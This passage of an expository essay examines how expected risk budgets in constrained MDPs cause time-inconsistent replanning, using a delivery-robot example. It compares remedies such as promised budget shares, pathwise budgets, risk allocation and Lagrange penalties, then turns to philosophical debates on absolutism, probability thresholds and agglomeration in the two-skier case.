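If the robot plans again before the second delivery with a fresh budget of 0.1, it compares its options with the safest way of making the remaining 99 deliveries. This comparison leaves out the risk it ran on the first delivery, because values cover only future deliveries. The new plan is to take the shortcut now and the street on the next 98 deliveries. The robot does the same before the third delivery and keeps putting off the cautious part of the plan, like a self-torturer who resolves each week that this turn of the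 dial will be the last. By the end it has taken 100 shortcuts and added 10 expected collisions, 100 times the limit, although every plan it made was within the limit.

Per-step slack of η = 0.1 would also permit a total loss of 10 over 100 decisions. The totals match because whole-trajectory slack turns into per-step slack when an agent replans at every step and keeps no record of past concessions. Each new plan loses at most δ from the present state. The plan's first action can't give up more than the whole plan does, because the size of a concession is measured assuming the safest possible conduct afterwards. So every choice the agent makes passes the per-step test with η = δ, at least on average if the agent randomises. This guarantees only that the total loss is at most Hδ over H steps, or δ/(1 − γ) with discounting. With γ = 0.99, the discounted bound is 100 times the loss the designer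 intended to allow.

The robot reaches this worst case because it prefers earlier gains. If each shortcut saved a little more time than the one before, the robot would keep reserving its budget for the last delivery and would take only one shortcut. If it had no preference about when it saved time, the result would depend on how the program breaks ties. In practice an agent often has reason to use its budget early, since discounting makes later gains worth less and a later opportunity may never come.

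The total also depends on how often the robot replans. Replanning every 50 deliveries adds 0.2 expected collisions, and replanning every ten adds 1. Engineers usually choose this interval for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the speed of the computer, so an engineer who installs a faster planner could multiply the robot's expected collisions without changing δ. A robot that loses its records whenever it restarts has the same problem, because each restart restores the full budget.

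### Haviv's example

Ordinary planning avoids these conflicts because of *Bellman's principle*. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) explains that the best policy from the first state is also the best from every state the agent can reach. Value iteration relies on this to find the best action in a state regardless of how the agent got there.

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the principle can fail when an MDP has a limit on an expected total or frequency, even if only one policy is optimal. Chong and colleagues reproduce his example. The process starts in state x and, with probability 0.5, moves to a part of the model that it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to state y, where the agent makes its only choice. Option a pays $10 a step.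 Option b pays $20 a step but puts the process in bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%.

From x, a plan to choose b gives an expected share of 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent has to plan on a. But if it had started at y, b would give a share of 10%, which is within the limit, and b yields twice as much as a. So the policy that is optimal from x isn't optimal from y.

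An agent at y has permanently escaped the worse part of the model, but it must still refuse b because of the time it might have spent there. This violates a requirement that Chong and colleagues quote from Shapiro, that the best decision shouldn't depend on scenarios the agent already knows can't happen. They attribute the problem to a limit that includes harm the agent can't prevent, and argue that limits should cover only the consequences of decisions.

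Slack already does much of this, because it measures loss from the best achievable result. Suppose that option a leads to bad states 5% of the time. Choosing b at y then gives up 5 percentage points, or 2.5 points on average as seen from x, and the unavoidable 20% doesn't count. But the inconsistency now runs in the other direction. With a slack of 3 points, the agent plans at x to choose b, but if it applies the same slack afresh at y, it can choose b only 60% of the time. Leaving out unavoidable harm doesn't remove the inconsistency, because the average at x still includes a branch that is no longer possible at y.

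The general reason Bellman's principle fails in such problems, according to *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), is that the standard by which the agent judges its options changes with the state. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) point out in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* that this change is easy to overlook. Under a limit on an expected final result, the best plan can still list an action for each state, so it looks like any other policy. But the actions depend on where the planner started and what the limit was, so the plan may not be optimal for someone who starts elsewhere.

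### How the starting point affects the best action

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an even smaller example with two states, left and right. An agent in the left state can stay, which earns nothing on either objective, or move right, which earns 1 on the secondary objective and loses 1 on the priority objective. An agent in the right state has no choice and earns 1 on both. For simplicity, only the first step counts. The agent starts on the left with probability β, and its expected priority reward must be at least zero.

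If an agent on the left moves with probability m, the expected priority reward is

(1 − β) − βm

The first term is the agent's gain when it starts on the right, and the second is its loss from moving when it starts on the left. The result stays at zero or above only if m is at most (1 − β)/β. The more likely the agent is to start on the right, the more it may move when it starts on the left.

Szepesvári uses a fixed standard, but the same thing happens with slack. The highest achievable priority reward is 1 − β, which the agent earns by always staying on the left. Moving with probability m loses βm of this, so a slack of δ allows m to be at most δ/β. The table gives the best probability of moving under each kind of limit:

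| Chance of starting on the left (β) | Fixed standard of 0 | Slack of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

An agent on the left has the same two options in every row, but what it should do depends on how likely it was to be there, so no single policy is best for every starting distribution. This also explains the change of plan in the coin-toss example. An agent that plans with β = 0.6 and a slack of 0.3 intends to move half the time. Once it finds itself on the left, the probability of being there is 1, so it recalculates and plans to move only 30% of the time.

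### What the strict agent gets right

A strictly lexicographic agent doesn't have this problem. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP with strictly ranked objectives and discount factors below 1, some policy is *uniformly optimal*, meaning that it is best from every state. The policy doesn't need to randomise or depend on the past. An agent that follows it can replan at any point without finding a better policy.

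Two of their assumptions about the agent's preferences explain why. The first is *memorylessness*: past events don't change how the agent ranks possible futures, except for events after which nothing matters any more. The second is the *independence axiom*, a standard part of the theory of rational choice under risk. It concerns three prospects X, Y and Z and any probability p above 0 and below 1:

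X is at least as good as Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z

Here pX + (1 − p)Z means getting X with probability p and Z otherwise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the independence axiom with a choice between two equally weighted coins. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Independence requires someone who prefers an apple to a banana to choose the coin with the apple, because the chance of chocolate is the same either way and shouldn't affect the choice.

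These assumptions allow an agent to plan one state at a time. Memorylessness means that the best future from a given state is the same whatever events led there. Independence means that this future is still best when the state is only one of several that the agent may reach by chance. The agent can therefore decide what to do at A without considering B, and it has no reason to change its plan when it reaches A.

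An expected budget violates independence, as the coin toss shows. Suppose the robot is certain to be at A and must choose between always taking the shortcut and always taking the street. With a budget of 0.1, it has to prefer the street, because the shortcut adds 0.2. If each option is instead mixed equally with a safe delivery at B, the mixture with the shortcut adds only 0.1 on average, which is within the budget, and saves 5 minutes. The mixture with the street saves nothing, so the robot now prefers the mixture with the shortcut. Independence rules out this reversal, because both mixtures contain the same delivery at B.

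Bowling and colleagues describe a reversal of this kind in a constrained MDP, along with a violation of the continuity axiom. The strict agent also violates continuity, which does no harm here, but it satisfies independence. Shakerinava and colleagues identify independence as the fundamental reason why the strict agent has a uniformly optimal policy while an agent in a constrained MDP may not. Shakerinava and colleagues also cite work by Colaço Carr and colleagues showing that a slightly weaker form of independence suffices when the possible courses of events branch like a tree.

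Even a small amount of slack brings the violation back, although strict ranking is itself whole-trajectory slack with δ = 0. The difference arises because concessions can't be negative. If their average is zero, every concession the agent has any chance of making must also be zero. A limit of zero at the start is therefore also a limit of zero at A and at B, and applying it again on arrival changes nothing. With any positive δ, the agent can give up more than δ on one branch and still meet the limit on average by giving up less on another.

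Per-step slack avoids the conflict too. Its test permits the same actions wherever the agent started, so value iteration over those actions finds the best permitted policy from every state. But with η = 0.1 the robot takes neither shortcut and saves no time. With η = 0.2 it takes both, which saves 5.5 minutes on average but adds 0.2 expected collisions. No value of η makes the robot take the shortcut only at A, because both shortcuts carry the same risk.

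Violating independence doesn't by itself make an agent irrational. Bowling and colleagues mention that many people were once sceptical of the theory because they found the axiom implausible. A designer who cares about the average number of collisions across all jobs may reasonably want the robot's conduct at A to depend on how careful it is at B. But a robot built to do this has to keep taking B into account after the toss has ruled it out.

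### Why not just follow the first plan?

The simplest reply is that time inconsistency harms only agents that reconsider. A robot that follows its first plan saves 5 minutes on average and adds 0.1 expected collisions, and no other plan within the budget saves more. In the example with 100 deliveries, it takes only one shortcut. It doesn't need a record of past concessions to follow the plan. As Szepesvári explains, for a given start, a policy that uses only the present state can do as well as one that uses the whole history. The robot only has to store the policy and follow it, provided that the state includes whatever matters to the plan, such as the number of the delivery.

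Chong and colleagues support this reply by proving that, under standard optimality conditions, the first plan is still optimal at every state it can reach if the planner adjusts the limit there. In Haviv's example, the process has a 50% chance of spending 20% of its time in bad states, so it can average at most 5% in the other case if the total is to stay at 12.5%. With a limit of 5% at y, option a is the right choice. In the coin-toss example, the adjusted limits are 0.2 at A and zero at B, which average to 0.1. On this view, the robot goes wrong on arrival because it applies a limit meant for A and B together to one of them alone.

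Their proof also uses a fixed penalty per unit of the limited quantity, the same at every state the plan can reach. The shortcut saves 50 minutes per expected collision at A and 5 at B. A robot that treated each expected collision as equivalent to a fixed delay between 5 and 50 minutes would take the shortcut at A and refuse it at B, both before and after the toss. The first plan is therefore coherent, because it makes the same trade-off between speed and safety in both places. If the robot decides afresh, it refuses a worthwhile shortcut half the time at A and takes a poor one half the time at B.

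However, Chong and colleagues suspect that the theorem wouldn't satisfy Haviv, and they describe a case in which the first plan looks much worse. A person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke before retirement to 30%, and has a very small chance ε of winning the lottery. Without a win, the best permitted choice falls short of that limit by a tenth of the total time. Because the limit applies to the average across both outcomes, the winner can use this unused tenth too, multiplied by (1 − ε)/ε because winning is rare. With ε = 0.01, that adds 9.9 to the winner's limit of 0.3. A share of time can't exceed 1, so the winner effectively has no limit. For any ε below 1/11, the best first plan is to squander the money after a win. Someone who reapplied the 30% limit after winning would save the money instead, which seems much more sensible.

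The same weakness lets the delivery robot take a route on which it is certain to collide, if the order is rare enough. In such cases changing the plan prevents a grave loss, whereas in the coin-toss example it only wastes time. The reply shows that following the first plan is the best way to meet an expected budget set at the start, but not that such a budget is the right limit. A designer who would be appalled to see the plan carried out in some unlikely situation should probably change the limit rather than rely on the robot to reconsider, because reconsidering would also refill its budget in ordinary situations.

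Following the first plan also requires somebody to decide which plan counts as first. Suppose the owner switches on one robot before the coin toss and an identical robot after it, and both end up at A. The first takes the shortcut and the second takes it only half the time, even though the street, the shortcut and δ are the same for both. For a robot with a single job, the start is fairly obvious. For one that works for years, the budget could cover each delivery, each day or the robot's whole working life, and each choice permits a different total. If the budget of 0.1 resets every day, a robot that uses all of it adds 36.5 expected collisions a year.

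A robot also has to replan when the world stops matching its model. If the city closes a street or opens a new one, the old policy may be impossible to carry out or much worse than an alternative. To avoid resetting its slack when it replans, the robot needs a record of how much it has already used and which later risks the old plan relied on avoiding. The stored policy doesn't contain that information.

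## Can an agent keep to a budget without changing its plans?

An agent with a whole-trajectory budget changes its plans when it applies the same limit again from a new starting point. Designers can prevent this by making the agent keep to its first plan, having it keep track of its remaining budget, dividing the allowance among decisions beforehand, or replacing the limit with a fixed penalty per unit of loss. In the coin-toss example, the shortcut adds 0.2 expected collisions at either A or B, but saves 10 minutes at A and only 1 minute at B. All four methods can reproduce the best plan for an expected budget of 0.1, which saves 5 minutes on average. They differ in how much the robot has to remember and whether its total loss is still limited.

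### Keeping to the plan

*Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) uses the term *dynamic choice problem* for a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. One example is a worker who always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever it is time to pay in.

Philosophers and economists distinguish three ways of handling such a problem. A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now and ignores the possibility that it will drop the plan later. A *sophisticated* agent, which the economist Peter Hammond studied, predicts its own later choices and makes the best choice it can now, given those predictions. A *resolute* agent, in the philosopher Edward McClennen's account, carries out the plan it adopted even where it would choose differently if starting from its present position.

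Sophistication doesn't help the robot in the coin-toss example, because the robot has no decision to make before the toss. It can only foresee that it will decide afresh on arrival and save just 2.75 minutes on average. If it could switch off its own replanning, it should be willing to sacrifice up to 2.25 minutes to do so. A resolute robot saves the full 5 minutes without needing to switch anything off.

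Sophistication does help in the example with 100 deliveries, where a naive robot starts each delivery with a new budget of 0.1 and takes every shortcut. A sophisticated robot foresees that it will take the shortcut on the last delivery, since that fits within the budget. On the 99th, a second shortcut would bring the loss from then on to 0.2, so it refuses. The same reasoning applies to every earlier delivery. The robot takes only the last shortcut and stays within 0.1 overall, although it would have preferred to save the time at the start. This works for any process with a fixed end, because if every later choice keeps the loss from that point on within δ, the safest action now does too, so the agent always has a permitted option.

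Sophisticated choice assumes *separability*, meaning the rational choice at a later stage depends only on what can still happen from there. In *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, Rabinowicz (2020) considers agents whose preferences violate the independence axiom, as preferences under an expected budget do. He favours a third policy, *wise choice*, which also aims at consistency but doesn't assume separability.

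The main objection to resolute choice is that the agent ignores what matters now. Once the robot is at A, its planned caution at B protects nobody, yet people near A face a risk of 2δ. A defender can answer that reconsidering would save less time without lowering the average risk. A person also needs willpower to follow a plan that no longer appeals. A program does not, but its stored plan is of little use once the map changes, and the robot then needs to know how much risk it may still take.

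### A share for every branch

We could provide this information by recording the robot's concessions and subtracting them from δ, but this doesn't always work. In the example with 100 deliveries, the first shortcut would use up the budget and the robot would take no more. But in the coin-toss example, the robot hasn't made any concessions when it arrives, so it still has 0.1 left at either place and makes the same decision as it would without the record. As *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* explains, an expected loss depends on all the branches that events could have taken, so the total on the current branch isn't enough to determine it.

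The solution in that paper is for the agent to carry a budget b and, with each action, promise a share b(s′) to every state that might come next. The shares have to satisfy

c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s′) ≤ b

where c(s, a) is the loss from the action itself, which for slack is the size of the concession. When the agent arrives in one of these states, the share it promised to that state becomes its new budget. The toss costs nothing, so the robot can choose any shares for A and B that average at most 0.1:

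| Share for A | Share for B | Shortcut at A | Shortcut at B | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | always | never | 5 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% of the time | 25% of the time | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | half the time | half the time | 2.75 |
| 0 | 0.2 | never | always | 0.5 |

The planner chooses a budget of 0.2 for A and zero for B. Chong and colleagues work out the same adjusted limits from the first plan, but here the robot carries them with it. If it replans at A with that budget, it still takes the shortcut. If it finds the shortcut closed, it can use the 0.2 on another route at A without reconstructing what it would have done at B.

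A robot that applies δ again on arrival behaves as if it had promised a slack of 0.1 to both places. Per-step slack is also a special case. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that always promises the full δ to every next state can give up at most (1 − γ)δ at the current step, which is the rule of Wray and colleagues.

Promised shares still allow heavy losses in rare situations, because a share of 1 for a state with a probability of one in 10,000 reduces the present budget by only 0.0001. A designer can prevent this by capping the shares. With a cap of 0.15, the best division in the coin-toss example gives 0.15 to A and 0.05 to B. A cap of δ sets the same limit from every state, which Wray calls universal slack, and the robot again saves 2.75 minutes.

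Finding the best shares takes a lot of computation if the agent is not allowed to randomise. The 2025 paper's method rounds the shares. It does at least as well on the secondary objective as the best policy within the budget, but may exceed the budget by a small amount ε. With one limit, its worst-case running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the sixth power of the number of states, and halving ε could multiply it by eight. If the number of limits grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that nearly meets all of them is NP-hard.

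The paper also tests the approach on the knapsack problem, where the rounding method almost always stayed within the budget. A faster version, which learns a function that sets the shares, exceeded the budget more often or by more, though not badly. It may be the only practical option for problems with very many states.

### A budget for every path

If the designer wants the limit of 0.1 to hold on every path, the robot can't take the shortcut at A or B, because the shortcut adds 0.2 at either one. Randomising doesn't help, because some path would still include the shortcut and exceed the limit. A pathwise budget depends on the largest promised share rather than the average, so giving B nothing leaves no more for A. The robot can therefore subtract each concession from its budget as it goes and make the same decisions before and after the toss. To be consistent in this example, though, it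 gives up the whole 5 minutes.

Learning agents can also carry a pathwise budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the designer's limit, and after each step with a cost of l it becomes

z ← (z − l) / γ

Dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in the next step's terms. If z falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step from then on. Sootla and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation holds for this enlarged state, so standard learning algorithms work on it without modification. They implement it as a software layer around the simulated environment and use it with several existing algorithms. A policy trained with one budget can also work with others, and training with random starting budgets produces one policy for a whole range of them, so a robot with half its allowance left doesn't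 need to learn a new policy.

In practice the penalty must be finite, so a large enough gain could still make overspending worthwhile. Sootla and colleagues show that as the penalty grows, the agent's optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty. If the size of each concession is known, the robot's program can instead disable every action whose concession exceeds the remaining budget. The safest action always remains available.

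An agent may need to keep track of past totals even without a budget. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) describe an agent that wants to maximise the product of its totals on two objectives, which currently stand at 0 and 10. If it counts only future rewards, gaining 1 on each objective seems better than gaining 10 on the first and nothing on the second, since the products are 1 and 0. With past rewards included, the products are 1 × 11 = 11 and 10 × 10 = 100, so the second option is better. Peng and colleagues prove that the best action depends on the state, the totals so far and the number of steps left. Their planning method rounds the totals to keep the number of cases manageable, and its guarantee requires that small changes in the totals have only small effects on the score. A strict budget doesn't meet this requirement,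 because even the smallest excess makes an acceptable total unacceptable.

### Dividing the risk in advance

Engineers who plan routes for aircraft and spacecraft often set a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during the whole trip. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, give the example of a passenger in a small automated aircraft who accepts a 1% chance that the itinerary fails but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

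The probability of at least one failure over a whole trip is hard to calculate, so Ono and Williams introduced *risk allocation*. The planner divides the total allowed risk among the separate risks and keeps each within its share. The probability of at least one failure is then at most the sum of the shares, by the union bound.

Equal shares are simple but wasteful. Ono and colleagues describe a racing driver who wants to finish quickly with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. With equal shares, the driver keeps the same distance from the wall everywhere. A better plan is to drive close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and stay well away from it on the straight, where being close saves no time.

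To find such a division, the planner can start with some set of shares, plan the best path for them, and look for places where the risk is well below the share. It then moves the surplus to places where the path uses its full share, and repeats the process with the new shares. This method needs an initial path that stays within every share. In *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018), the planner instead moves the surplus to places where the risk exceeds the share, so it can start from a path that exceeds some of the shares.

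We can apply risk allocation to the coin toss by treating the shortcut's 0.2 as a 20% chance of a single collision. Seen from the start, always taking the shortcut at A carries a risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the planner gives the whole allowance to A. Once the robot is at A, that share becomes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, the same share the robot promised to A in the earlier calculation.

How much of the allowance this method wastes depends on how the risks are related. In the coin-toss example, a collision at A rules out one at B, so the sum of the risks is exactly the overall chance of a collision. Small independent risks waste almost none of the allowance, but if 100 equal risks always occur together, 99% of it goes unused. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the cases with little waste, because hitting an obstacle at one moment doesn't usually imply hitting one at another.

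A planner that fixes the shares in advance also can't adjust them to what the robot learns along the way. If a delivery turns out to offer no shortcut, the robot can safely pass its unused share to the next one when the share limits the risk in every case, but not when it only limits the average. Suppose the robot ends up at B, takes the street, and carries the "unused" 0.1 over to a second job. At A it would have spent 0.2, so the average over both jobs is now 0.15. The safe delivery at B already offset the extra risk at A, so the robot can't also use it to justify more risk on the second job.

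### A fixed price for risk

The robot could also treat each expected collision as equivalent to a fixed delay instead of keeping a budget. The shortcut saves 50 minutes per expected collision at A and 5 at B, so if the fixed delay is 20 minutes, the robot takes the shortcut only at A, whether it decides before or after the toss. It doesn't need to remember a plan or keep a record of past concessions.

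But a fixed rate of minutes saved per collision doesn't limit the total number of expected collisions. Over 100 such jobs, the robot adds 10 expected collisions on average, or 20 if all the jobs happen to be at A. Safety also loses its priority, because the robot would accept a guaranteed collision to save 21 minutes. Hardly any designer would deliberately choose such a low rate. Yet a budget of 0.1 leads to the same choices in this example, and a designer who thinks only about the budget may not notice how little time the robot needs to save for each collision.

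Planners adjust a weight λ on the priority loss, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, to match a given budget, much as Skalse and colleagues do during training. The weight must then stay fixed. If the robot recalculates it on arrival to fit a budget of 0.1 again, it gets 50 minutes per expected collision at A and 5 at B. With these weights, the robot is indifferent between the shortcut and the street in both places, and the inconsistency returns.

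Even the right penalty may not reproduce the best plan when that plan is random. With δ = 0.05, the best plan takes the shortcut at A half the time. The robot always takes the shortcut and exceeds the budget if the penalty is below 50, and never takes it if the penalty is above 50. At exactly 50, taking it always, never or half the time are all equally good, so the robot has no reason to choose half the time.

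In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári shows that this problem is general. Once the weight on the constraint is fixed, the agent has an ordinary MDP with one reward, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. If no deterministic policy solves the original problem, the weight alone can't identify a policy that does. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses at random with equal probabilities, Alice does equally well with any strategy, but she must also randomise equally to stop Bob from adjusting his play to exploit her. Similarly, the planner needs a policy that remains good even if the weight is adjusted in response to it.

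This also affects learning programs that adjust the policy together with the weight on the budget constraint (the Lagrange multiplier). In Szepesvári's simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, only the quantity adjusted more slowly settled at its correct value. When the program adjusted the weight more slowly, the policy kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. He therefore recommends adjusting the policy slowly and the weight quickly, and notes that almost all learning papers that use two speeds do the opposite.

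A penalty can also depend on the running total. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies agents that run indefinitely under a limit on their average loss per step. Suppose the delivery robot may add an average of 0.001 expected collisions per delivery. Its state then includes a balance, which falls by 0.001 whenever it takes the street and rises by 0.004 whenever it takes an alley with a risk of 0.005. While the balance is at or below zero, further risk adds no penalty. Above zero, the penalty for each additional unit rises steadily with the balance until it reaches a maximum. Lowering the balance again reverses the penalty, so the total penalty depends only on the final balance.

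Because the penalty follows a fixed formula, the reward stays the same while the agent learns, whereas it changes when a program keeps adjusting a multiplier. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total excess over the limit and the total shortfall in reward each grow at most roughly in proportion to √T over T steps. Going from 10,000 to a million steps could increase the total excess tenfold, while the average excess per step falls to a tenth. The method is efficient in theory, but ten times as many steps may take about 300 times as much computation.

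### Where a budget begins and ends

None of these methods determines what period a budget should cover. Suppose the robot has 100 coin-toss jobs. A separate pathwise budget of 0.1 for each job rules out every shortcut. A single pathwise budget of 10 for all the jobs has the same total but allows 50 shortcuts. About half the jobs will be at A, and if the robot uses the budget only there, it takes about 48 shortcuts on average and saves about 480 minutes. With an expected budget, it would save 500. Over a long period, the number of jobs at A is predictable enough that the robot loses very little time by keeping to the limit on every path.

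However, a long period also allows the robot to concentrate its risks, since it could take all 50 shortcuts in the same week or on the same street. A designer might therefore combine a budget for the year with a smaller one for each day or district. If the robot is still learning, the designer also has to decide whether the budget covers training. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* mentions work by Brantley and colleagues on limits that apply to the total cost of all episodes rather than to each episode separately.

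A budget with a fixed end gives the robot a reason to use up whatever is left. If it has five jobs to go and enough budget for five shortcuts, it will take the shortcut even at B, where that saves only a minute. The designer could prevent this by requiring each shortcut to save at least 20 minutes per expected collision, as well as fit the remaining budget. The robot would then refuse the shortcut at B even on its last job, and the budget would still cap the total.

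Letting the robot carry unused budget into the next period removes the rush to use it at the end, but also lets the robot save enough to permit a grave loss. With a daily budget of 0.1, ten days without a concession would permit a collision with probability 1. Discounting has a similar effect even without separate periods. Under the update rule of Sootla and colleagues with γ = 0.99, an unused budget of 0.1 grows by about 1% at each step and exceeds 1 after 230 careful deliveries. The designer could cap how much the robot may save, but once the robot reaches the cap, it again has a reason to use its budget.

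Yu and colleagues limit the long-run average, which avoids having to choose an end date or a discount factor. They point out that a limit on discounted cost doesn't necessarily keep this average within bounds. But a surplus carries over in their method too. With an allowance of 0.001 per delivery, a robot that takes the street 1,000 times has a balance of −1 and can then take an action that is certain to cause a collision without incurring a penalty. Since no finite number of steps affects a long-run average, a robot could also do a great deal of harm in its first year and still meet the limit if it ran safely forever afterwards. Someone still has to decide how long a period of careful conduct can make up for a dangerous one.

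## Can risky acts that are each permissible be wrong together?

Small risks add up for people as they do in a robot's budget, and moral philosophers disagree about what follows. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, use this accumulation to argue against absolutism, the view that some kinds of act, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. People are rarely certain whether an act is of the forbidden kind, so an absolutist has to say how much risk is acceptable. A natural answer is to set a probability threshold, but two acts can each fall below it while the pair exceeds it. The theory then seems to require each act and forbid doing both.

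Jackson and Smith have in mind prohibitions that depend on the act itself and not on its alternatives, such as a ban on killing the innocent. In the explanation that Lee-Stronach quotes in *Morality, Uncertainty*, they contrast these with classical utilitarianism, which also absolutely forbids something, failing to produce the most utility, but whether an act fails in this way depends on what else the agent could have done.

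### Two skiers

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, sets out their main example. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A rescuer with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. The rescuer believes that one ought to kill a culpable attacker in defence of others but must never kill someone who poses a threat innocently. The rescuer can't tell whether the skiers are trying to kill people or have no idea what they are doing.

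Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Killing an innocent person is wrong, whatever the benefits.
2. If the killer is unsure whether the person is innocent, the prohibition applies when the chance of innocence is above 5%. Below that, a large enough benefit decides the matter, and saving ten people is large enough.
3. The first skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, so the rescuer ought to shoot him. The same is true of the second.
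4. If the rescuer shoots both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. This is above 5%, so the rescuer ought not to shoot both.
5. If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they ought to do both. This is the principle of *agglomeration*.
6. By steps 3 and 5, the rescuer ought to shoot both skiers, which contradicts step 4.

The argument uses agglomeration only at step 5, to turn the two verdicts on single shots into a verdict on the pair. Steps 3 and 4 are about different things, a single shot and a pair of shots, so a theory could include both without contradiction. Dropping agglomeration removes the contradiction, but the rescuer still can't act on all the verdicts, because nobody can shoot the first skier, shoot the second and also avoid shooting both.

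With more skiers, the gap between the single act and the series widens:

| Skiers shot | Chance that at least one is innocent | People saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10 |
| 2 | 7.84% | 20 |
| 17 | just over 50% | 170 |

Raising the threshold only delays the problem, since the combined risk of 17 shots would exceed even 50%. The figures assume independent risks, but the argument requires only that some such cases exist, and they are easy to find.

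Jackson and Smith also consider a rescuer who is such a good shot that one bullet could kill both skiers. Firing it is a single act with a risk of 7.84%, so the threshold forbids it, although it permits shooting each skier with a separate bullet. This version assumes only that the number of bullets makes no moral difference, so it doesn't need agglomeration.

The probability threshold has the form of per-step slack. Suppose the priority objective is to avoid killing innocent people and the secondary objective is to save lives. Holding fire carries no risk of killing an innocent person, so each shot concedes 0.04, and a per-step test with η = 0.05 permits each one, no matter how many the rescuer has already fired. The risks add up as they do on the delivery robot's shortcuts. However, the threshold is a fixed standard, so it may forbid every option, whereas slack always permits the safest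 one.

### Could an absolutist do without a threshold?

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers two alternatives for the absolutist and finds both worse. The first is to forbid any act that has even the slightest chance of being the forbidden kind. Almost every act has some such chance. If breaking promises were absolutely wrong, for example, every action would be wrong, because anything people do might break a promise they have forgotten making. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to be the forbidden kind, but almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply.

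Some absolutists might hope to make the first alternative bearable by limiting the prohibition to intended harm. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but perhaps he can be certain that he doesn't intend to kill any. Philosophers call this distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm the *doctrine of double effect*. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions. Huemer adds that an agent may be certain of the intention and still uncertain whether the victim is innocent. For example, the rescuer intends to kill the skier but doesn't know whether the skier is innocent.

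The absolutist could answer that only someone who aims to harm innocent people as such breaks the rule. Huemer replies with the example of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot could say that he didn't care whether the inhabitants were innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. Defenders of double effect can't accept this excuse, because they regard such bombing as a standard example of what their doctrine condemns. Once they say that having good reason to believe the victims innocent is enough to break the rule, they have to say how strong that reason must be, which again requires a threshold.

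### When should permissions combine?

The simplest agglomeration principle for permissible acts, that if each of two acts is permissible then doing both is permissible, is false. Huemer gives the example of Susan, who has to defuse a bomb. Cutting either the red wire or the blue wire will defuse it, but cutting both will set it off, so she may cut either wire but not both. Huemer therefore adds a condition: if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. He calls this principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Susan's case doesn't meet the condition, because once she has cut the blue wire she must not cut the red one.

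The skier case seems to meet the added condition. Shooting the first skier doesn't change the chance that the second is innocent or the number of people the second skier's avalanche would kill. Huemer also notes that Frank Jackson himself objected in 1985 to the principle that if a person ought to do each of two things, the person ought to do both, but says that Jackson's counterexamples don't affect the version with the added condition.

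Huemer extends the problem from prohibitions to any theory with *lexical priority*, on which one kind of reason outweighs any quantity of some lesser good. Derek Parfit, for instance, suggested that no quantity of lesser things could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Huemer gives an example in which the priority is something to achieve. Someone has $20,000 to give away and can either help poor people or support two struggling artists who need $10,000 each. Suppose again that the threshold is 5% and that each artist has an independent 4% chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift to an artist would be a mistake on its own, because its chance of success is below the threshold and the money would do more good among the poor. But the two gifts together have a 7.84% chance of producing a masterpiece, which is above the threshold, so the donor should support both artists.

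### Counting the risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, keep the threshold but base the prohibition on what an individual is entitled to object to. The first skier could object if his own chance of being killed while innocent were too high, but the risk to the second skier gives him no further complaint. Neither skier faces a risk above 5%, so the rescuer may shoot both, however many bullets this takes. On this view step 4 is false, because the 7.84% isn't a risk to anyone in particular. The same reasoning permits all 17 shots.

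This answers the original example well. Two separate risks to the same person could still be individually permissible but wrong together, though Huemer admits that such cases are rarer.

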